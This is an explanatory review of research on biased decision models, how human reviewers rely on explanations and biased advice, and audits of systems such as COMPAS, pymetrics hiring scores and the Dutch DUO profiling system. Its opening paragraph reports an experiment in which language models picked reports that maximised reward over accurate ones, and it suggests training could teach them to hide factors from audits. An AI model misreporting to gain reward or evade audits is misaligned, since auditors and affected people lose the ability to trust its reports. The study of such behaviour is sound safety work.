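The five actual language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were less strategic. Each model chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest reward, whether or not it was accurate. When they had only a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less. So the experiment does not show that current models leave out factors to avoid audits. But training that repeatedly rewarded reports that scored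 well could teach them to do so, much as Google's penalty led to fewer mentions of shortcuts.

The automated search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* avoids this problem at the first step because it takes its candidate factors from the applications instead of the model's explanations. An employer could do something similar by testing race, sex and age in every audit, whatever reasons the model gives. As in tests of feature attributions, changing one factor at a time would still miss cases in which either of two details is enough to produce the decision. A paired-input test measures how a model responds to altered applications. How many real applicants lose an interview because of the model's response also depends on who applies and how the employer uses that response, so it can only be measured from hiring records.

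## Experiments with people who use explanations and biased advice

Many employers have a person check a hiring system's recommendations. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Employers expect these reviewers to catch the model's mistakes, including discriminatory ones, and often expect explanations to help.

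Researchers compare how often people accept correct and incorrect advice. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right about 80 of 100 applicants. A reviewer accepts 90% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. That means accepting 72 correct recommendations and rejecting 8 wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, the total is 76 + 4 = 80. Accuracy is unchanged, but the reviewer now corrects half as many of the model's mistakes. In a survey, the reviewer might also report more trust in the model, which could be mistaken for evidence that the explanation helped.

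### Seeing how a model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its shorter version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

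People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of a longer formula. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting a large mistake. When the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to its price than people who did not. The test statistics imply a modest difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 to 0.4 in the second and fourth.

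This difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment, but note that reading the formula was how they themselves had found the flaw. A readable lending model could likewise help an auditor find a weakness in advance but make a loan officer less likely to notice it in a particular application.

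Some earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but mainly with models that were much better than the people using them. In one study, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with the model's help. The model alone reached 87%, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked helpful.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and analysed results from about 100 people in each condition. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People working with the model were right 89% of the time when they saw its confidence in each answer. When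 the words behind the model's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different.

The average again combined opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, where people could spot the model's mistakes more easily, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Replacing the automatic highlights with ones chosen by an expert made no significant difference, so the quality of the explanations did not account for the disappointing averages.

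### Newer evidence and fluent explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a later meta-analysis, supports the main finding. People given a model's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help, but only a little better than people given the advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with weaker safeguards against distorted results tended to report larger gains, so even the small average benefit may be an overestimate.

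Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when a model is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2025 re-analysis of 74 studies, found only 10 with conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. None of the studies compared people who received this feedback with people who did not. Feedback may help, but it is probably not enough alone. Bansal and colleagues gave it after every answer and still found no overall benefit from explanations.

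Language models can write a persuasive paragraph in support of almost any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared predictions alone with predictions accompanied by written explanations, including some designed to be extremely persuasive. People relied on the model more when it gave an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases in which the prediction was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers had not planned to analyze correct and wrong predictions separately, so this analysis needs repeating, but the result matches the older experiments with highlighted words.

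Another experiment suggests that fluent explanations may be particularly risky when a model recommends rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked people to evaluate proposals with no advice, with a language model's recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The recommendation alone brought people's decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding the rationale did not. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, apparently about the same experiment, reports that people given rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, including when the experts would have accepted the proposal. Both are trade articles with few details. If the effect carries over to hiring, employers would rarely discover it, because they don't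 see how rejected candidates would have performed.

Explanations sometimes help people resist bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both the person and the model had been wrong, seeing the model's explanation moved people towards the correct answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth the effort to read. They found that explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers in some situations, with a greater benefit on difficult tasks. A hiring manager with a hundred applications to read may have little reason to study each explanation, particularly if checking it takes as long as reading the résumé.

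### Whether explanations reveal discrimination

An explanation might still help a reviewer notice that a model treats men and women differently. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with 600 people, who read 14 short biographies and decided whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations. One group saw no explanation. Another saw highlights from a model that used gendered words such as "husband" and "wife", and a third saw highlights from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The researchers had trained both models and chosen biographies on which the models agreed.

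The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people. The models labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. A reviewer who could detect bias would have overridden these six recommendations and accepted the other eight.

People who saw gendered highlights overrode more recommendations, but they overrode correct ones as well as wrong ones. They were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 59.5% for people without explanations and 56.9% for people with job-related highlights. None of these differences was significant.

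Explanations nevertheless changed the gap in errors between men and women. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers but 21.9% of men professors, a gap of about 19 percentage points. Gendered highlights reduced the gap to 9.7 points, partly because people made fewer mistakes about women and partly because they made more about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap.

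The overrides in the gendered condition made the outcome fairer, as measured by how equal the error rates were. But the reviewers had become more suspicious of stereotypical recommendations without getting better at telling which were wrong. Their suspicion helped in this test because 12 of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype and half of those were wrong, so even occasional random overrides of them would have narrowed the gap in error rates. If the model had instead favoured women when labelling people as professors, overriding in the same direction would have widened the gap.

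The reviewers' fairness ratings also poorly reflected how fair the models were. They rated the model with job-related highlights 3.53 out of 5 and the one with gendered highlights 2.54, although both made the same mistakes about the same people. Reviewers who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. Similarly, a lender could avoid suspicion by citing postcode instead of ethnicity in its explanations, without changing how it treats anyone.

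Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used a protected attribute, but not when it used a proxy for one. In both cases, explanations tended to increase agreement with the biased model. Telling people about the bias helped them recognise unfairness that worked through a proxy and make fairer decisions, but this requires someone to have measured the bias already.

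A newer approach gives reviewers information about fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations based on stated fairness criteria in simulated parole decisions. The explanations improved decisions slightly but did not significantly reduce participants' tendency to defer to the model. Participants may also have moved towards the values the criteria expressed, so the choice of criterion could influence who gets parole.

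### When people learn a model's bias

Reviewers who accept a model's biased advice pass on its bias in those cases, and they may also start to make biased judgements of their own. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to a model and back to other people.

The researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65% of new groups "more sad". The same kind of classifier was 96% accurate when trained on the correct answers, so the task was not too hard for it.

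Noise in the human answers probably caused the amplification. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on nearly perfect labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it showed the same 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it labelled every group "more sad", much as an approval threshold can turn a small bias into an all-or-nothing result.

Another 50 people then worked with the biased classifier. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers also changed, even though they gave them before seeing the classifier's. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier, 56.3% on average while working with it, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials.

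For comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier with people. Participants who studied the first group's answers then chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Among new participants who saw these people's answers, the rate did not change significantly (50.6% to 51.5%). They switched their answers in only 11% of disagreements.

The classifier had more influence partly because its bias was stronger and partly because people knew it was a machine. When the researchers described the classifier as another person, participants' "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they described the human answers as coming from AI, the figure rose to 54.6%. The human-only chain had a smaller bias to pass on, and participants gave the human answers less weight, so it does not show that people never pass on bias.

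In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made people's estimates drift upwards, from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The researchers measured equally large effects from the two algorithms, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer's assurance that a system has not affected their judgement is therefore weak evidence.

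The effect also appeared in a social judgement. Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and 85% of the images were of white men. After seeing them, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

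Glickman and Sharot's face experiment shows only one pass through the feedback loop, because they did not train a new classifier on the answers of people who had worked with the old one. It therefore does not show the continued growth in bias that mathematical models of feedback can produce. They also do not establish how long the effect on people lasts.

### Choosing candidates with biased recommendations

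A University of Washington experiment tested biased advice in a task closer to real hiring. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people about 16 occupations. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected this person, so every remaining decision selected two candidates from one group and one from the other.

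The researchers generated the recommendations themselves to control the bias. Under "moderate" bias, the recommendations matched the average preferences of three real language models in a simulated résumé search, or reversed them. Under "severe" bias, the system recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table compares how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates. The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

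| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
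| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly and resisted severely biased ones only slightly. They did not amplify the bias already in the system's recommendations, but the system created a large disparity in their choices, where choices made without advice had shown no significant disparity.

Distrusting the advice gave people only limited protection from its bias. People who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6 points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the system was severely biased against those candidates. People who rated the recommendations as unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. These comparisons were exploratory,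 and participants gave their ratings only after making their choices.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case ones linked to race and social status, and employers sometimes use it in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices by about 13 points towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant, and people's test scores did not predict their choices. The result justifies a larger trial but is not strong enough for an employer to rely on such training.

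Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the same researchers, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fail to address this influence. The experiment supports that concern, but participants had little chance to detect the bias because each saw at most one severely biased list. Two recommendations for white candidates on a single list could simply mean that those candidates looked slightly better. Only a count over many lists would reveal the pattern, and participants did not receive one.

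The qualified candidates were also about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment shows that biased advice can sway people's choices in close cases, which are common when many qualified people apply for one job. It does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because a system recommended someone else.

### When human review helps

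Human review can improve decisions when people and models make different mistakes. In the experiment with beer reviews, people and the model together were more accurate than either alone. People need a way to recognise the model's mistakes, such as knowledge that the model lacks or a signal that a case is unusual. The message about bedrooms and bathrooms worked because it directed people to the facts the model had mishandled.

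*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people accept more answers from language models, both right and wrong, while sources they could check reduced their acceptance of wrong ones. Indicators of uncertainty also helped in some studies, but could slow people down. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the most useful support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from a model's errors.

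Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation is a simple precaution, but it may become less effective over time. It worked in the apartment experiment, where people made all their first estimates before they encountered the model. In the face experiment, people also answered before seeing the classifier's answer each time, but their first answers became more biased as they gained experience with it. An employer could check for this change by regularly giving reviewers some applications without recommendations and comparing their choices over time.

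To detect discrimination, reviewers also need information about groups, which explanations of single decisions cannot give them. Selection rates and paired-input test results would provide it, and the findings on proxies suggest that people can use it. Reviewers also need the authority and time to override the system, but these experiments tested neither.

The people who priced apartments, sorted biographies, judged faces and chose candidates were all recruited online to do short tasks for small payments. They had no colleagues to consult and no responsibility for the people they judged. Professional recruiters may know more about the job and take more care. In the résumé experiment, hiring experience did not predict how people responded to the advice, but probably few participants were full-time recruiters. Professionals may also use the same system for months, which would give them more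 time both to discover its mistakes and to absorb its bias.

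## Audits of deployed systems using real decision records

The best-known audit based on real decision records concerns COMPAS, a US tool that predicts reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores through a public records request and checked which defendants reoffended over the next two years.

### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reported that predictions of reoffending were correct about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that the mistakes differed greatly between the two groups. The table counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

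| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, rejected this conclusion. It argued that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone and that COMPAS met this standard, since about six in ten defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, whatever their race.

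These two kinds of equality conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. If $p$ is a group's base rate, here the share of its members who reoffend, then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-\text{miss rate}).$$

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose a group has 1,000 members and a base rate of 30%, and the tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35%. Of the 300 people who will reoffend, the tool flags 195. They make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags 325 people in total, including 130 of the 700 who will not reoffend. The false positive rate is therefore 19%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 50%, the same precision and miss rate produce about 217 false positives among the 500 people who will not reoffend, a rate of 43%.

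A developer could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up equality on another measure. Lowering the rate from 43% to 19% in the group with the higher base rate, at the same precision, would raise the share of reoffenders the tool misses in that group from 35% to 72%. The formula does not determine which measure should take priority. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which depends on precision, while a defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

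The formula also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica's figures imply base rates of about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, but records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of this difference comes from policing.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's dataset contained too many people who had reoffended, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error distorts precision, which depends on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. It has little effect on the false positive rate, which uses only non-reoffenders, or on the miss rate, which uses only reoffenders, so ProPublica's main finding still holds after the correction.

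### When the system predicts the wrong thing

ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the outcome they were supposed to predict, which can't reveal whether the developers chose the wrong outcome. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in a commercial system that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the system predicted patients' future health care costs, and its users treated high costs as a sign of medical need. But less had been spent on care for Black patients than for white patients with comparable illnesses.

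Suppose spending averages $2,000 per chronic condition for white patients and $1,500 for Black patients, and the system selects everyone with predicted costs of at least $6,000. At those averages, a white patient qualifies with three conditions but a Black patient needs four, even if the system predicts every patient's costs correctly.

The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. If the score had measured need, the two groups would have been equally ill on average. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The audit was possible because the researchers had data on patients' health as well as their costs. A lender or employer may have no such second measure.

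Auditors found a similar problem in a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children to identify those whose rights are at risk. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the audit without naming the country. The authors' firm, Eticas, delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The model predicted whether a child would enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose this target because the model could predict it best, rather than because it was the closest measure of harm. Many children suffer serious harm without ever entering such a programme, so the system favours children who resemble the agency's past cases.

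The system's headline accuracy figure was also misleading. It was 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that the model ranks every separated child above every other child. But the system sends alerts only for the top 5% of scores, and at that threshold it missed 27% of the children who were later separated. Separation affects about 3 children in 1,000. In a population of 100,000, the system would flag 5,000 children, including about 219 of the 300 who were later separated. More than 95% of its alerts would be for children who were not later separated.

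Children from indigenous communities received higher predicted risks than other children, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. This omission made the disparity harder to monitor. The report is unpublished, so outsiders can't check these figures or find out whether the ministry acted on them.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of one vendor's hiring recommendations across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, provided records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the findings.

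Applicants to these employers played online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Positions attracted 2,404 applications on average, so the researchers assume that employers usually rejected applicants who were not recommended without human review.

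The researchers applied the *four-fifths rule*, which US regulators use to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves scrutiny. A position counts as adverse to a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ is the selection rate of the most selected group, $s_2$ is the rate of the group in question, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the selection rate of both groups together. The difference is significant if $z$ is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. With 400 white and 100 Black applicants, $z$ is 2.7 and the position is adverse. With 160 white and 40 Black applicants, $z$ is only 1.7 and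 the position passes, although the rates are the same.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures with the same result, and the official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow such pooling. But US employment guidelines call for each job to be assessed separately.

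When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found 136 positions that were adverse to Black applicants. Because they had run hundreds of tests, they applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, which left 82. These 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by Stanford HAI, the institute involved, wrongly gives 26% as the share of applicants.) For Asian applicants, 47 positions were adverse, and they received 14.7% of that group's applications.

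The researchers report that 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.6%) were adverse to Black applicants. They excluded any position where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. Dividing by all 1,746 positions would give 4.7%, but would count the 974 untested positions as having passed.

### Why pooling hides the gap

Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table adds invented numbers to this example.

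| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 140 of 200 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Finance | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 170 of 300 (57%) | 170 of 300 (57%) | 1.00 |

The pooled recommendation rates are identical, but Black applicants for the finance job are half as likely as white applicants to be recommended.

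A milder version of this probably occurred in the pymetrics data. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the most selected group's rate in the 82 adverse positions, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. These make up 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants, enough to raise their pooled rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate. This suggests Black applicants did comparatively well elsewhere, or applied more often for positions where the models recommended most people. Only four positions were adverse to white applicants after the correction, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare.

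Race is missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may collect it. Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the adverse positions, since many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. The percentages could be wrong in either direction, because applicants who stated their race may differ from those who did not.

The cause of the disparities is also uncertain. pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from each model before using it, and an earlier audit it funded confirmed this for seven models. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that she suspects behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone close to poverty may treat risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also notes that the models learn from each firm's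 current employees, who may not be very diverse. She calls the proxy explanation a guess, and the study contains no causal evidence.

An adverse result can justify an investigation under US law but does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers did not know how well the games predict performance at work, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. They also did not see who the employers hired.

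### Repeated rejection by one vendor

When many employers use the same vendor, the same model may score a person's applications to several of them. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models used for jobs at more than one company. The vendor, pymetrics, reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who applies during that period for two jobs that share a model receives the same score for both. Few people in the data applied for two such jobs, but different models can also produce similar scores from the same game results.

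Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications overall, so if decisions were independent at that rate, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected for all four ($0.418^4$). The researchers used a more exact baseline, based on each position's rejection rate, and found that rejection for every position was significantly more common than expected. Among the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, although independent decisions at the average rate would have produced almost no such cases.

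However, sharing a vendor may not be the only reason for repeated rejection. Someone whose skills suit few jobs would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used a different system. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the invented résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, so the experiment could not show how much differences in applicant quality contribute. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of quality for the pymetrics applicants.

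The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 past applicants through 495 of its models, including models for jobs those people had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so none was unsuitable for every job by the vendor's own standards. The researchers then limited each person to models for jobs that similar applicants had sought. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

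### An employment agency, stage by stage

The pymetrics records cover only one step in hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) follows candidates through a longer process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers.

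| Stage | What happens | What the agency does not know or record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer states its requirements | Whether the requirements are discriminatory, since no documented check exists |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | The terms |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles, with optional filters that include sex and age | The matching method and the filters used |
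| 5. Results | TalentClue returns some of the profiles | Who is missing from the results |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses candidates | The reasons |
| 7. Employer's decision | The employer interviews and hires | Most outcomes |

The audit could therefore compare groups only at a few points. At registration, women made up 51.5% of candidates, close to their share of the city's workforce. No candidates aged 55 or over appeared at any point, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the workforce. The agency may be failing to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

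At the matching stage, women's profiles went to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average than those for men's profiles. Women were also matched to lower-paid vacancies within 15 of the 20 sectors, so the difference did not arise only because men and women work in different sectors.

At the shortlisting stage, the gap depended on the type of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
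|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women made up 49.8% of the people recorded as hired, not significantly different from their share at registration. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of this overall result alone would have missed the gaps in mid-salary and full-time jobs. The shortlisting figures support this, but the hiring figure is the least reliable in the audit because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions.

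The data also can't show whether the gaps in shortlisting came from the pool of candidates, TalentClue's ranking or the analysts' choices. They contain no information about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records don't list gender. The same candidate can appear in many pairings, so standard significance tests, which treat each pairing as independent, make the results look more certain than they are.

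Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for men, but the first figure represents only about 10 of 285 cases. The figures for candidates from outside the EU seem to contain an error. Galdón-Clavell reports that 0.077% of this group of 242 were sent to employers, but even one person would be 0.4%.

The gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A gap measured in points tends to shrink when both rates fall, but that does not fully explain the change. If the two groups were equally large, women were shortlisted at about 69% of men's rate in 2017 and about 87% in 2022. The agency may have become fairer, or its mix of candidates and vacancies may have changed. Either way, an audit from 2017 would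 not have described the 2022 system well.

### Auditing without group data

An organisation that does not record ethnicity can't compare ethnic groups directly, and European privacy law restricts collecting such data. Auditors faced this problem with a scoring system that the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used from 2012 to 2023. Students who lived away from their parents could receive a grant, and DUO used the scores to help choose which students to investigate for false claims about where they lived.

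*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scoring rules, which did not mention ethnicity. A student received points for age and distance from their parents, sometimes with an adjustment for differences in recorded ages. DUO multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses and by 0.8 for university. Before any adjustment, a 21-year-old who lived 7 km from their parents scored 66, or "high risk", on one of those vocational courses but 44, or "medium risk", at university.

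For the first audit, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied data on where students and their parents were born. It released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, for groups of students with the same type of education, age band and distance from their parents. The auditors found from these totals that the inputs were proxies for a non-European migration background, meaning that a student or a parent was born outside Europe. Students on vocational courses and students who lived near their parents were more likely to have this background. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination.

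Holstege and colleagues then tested whether a clustering method could have identified the affected students without any data on origin. It works as follows:

1. Start with all students in one cluster and note which of them the system rates as high risk.
2. Take the cluster in which this rating varies most, and split it into two groups of students with similar education, age and distance.
3. Keep the split if both groups are large enough and at least one has a high-risk share no lower than before. Repeat until no more splits qualify.
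4. Compare the clusters on the 20% of students held back from the earlier steps. Without this precaution, the method would tend to find significant differences even where none exist, because it looks for clusters that differ.

The method produced three clusters for 2014. Holstege and colleagues used the official totals only after the clustering, to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

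| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | university students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | vocational students living near their parents |

Clusters with a higher share of high-risk students also had a higher estimated share of students with a non-European background. The 2019 data gave a similar result for two clusters. In one, 17% of students were high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

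However, the agreement is only partial. By the 2014 figures, about 41% of the students in cluster 3 had a non-European background, and only about a third of all students with that background were in cluster 3. If origin made no difference to the ratings within each cluster, the system would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 18% of other students. This gap is substantial, but much smaller than the one between 50% and 3%.

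The clusters alone also do not show that ethnicity is involved, and the link to migration background came from the official statistics. Any risk score rates some kinds of people higher than others, and here an auditor could have learned which kinds from DUO's scoring table. Clustering would be more useful with a model that nobody can read, because it could suggest which groups an auditor should ask a statistics office about.

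Neither method could show whether the system wrongly suspected one group more often, because DUO had manually checked only 3,179 students.

### What auditors can learn from outputs, records and models

These audits relied on different kinds of access. An auditor with *black-box* access sees only a system's inputs and outputs, but may be able to submit new cases. *White-box* access lets the auditor examine the model itself. Documents about how developers chose the target and tested the model provide further evidence.

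In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how much limited data can mislead an auditor. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 people on low incomes. They then gave simulated auditors incomplete or altered data and compared the results with an audit of the full data.

Simple totals for each group usually gave accurate disparities, even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, except with small samples or very heavy noise. Totals suit public reporting, but an auditor who receives only totals can't break them down further by job, stage or year. The earlier pymetrics figures had this limitation.

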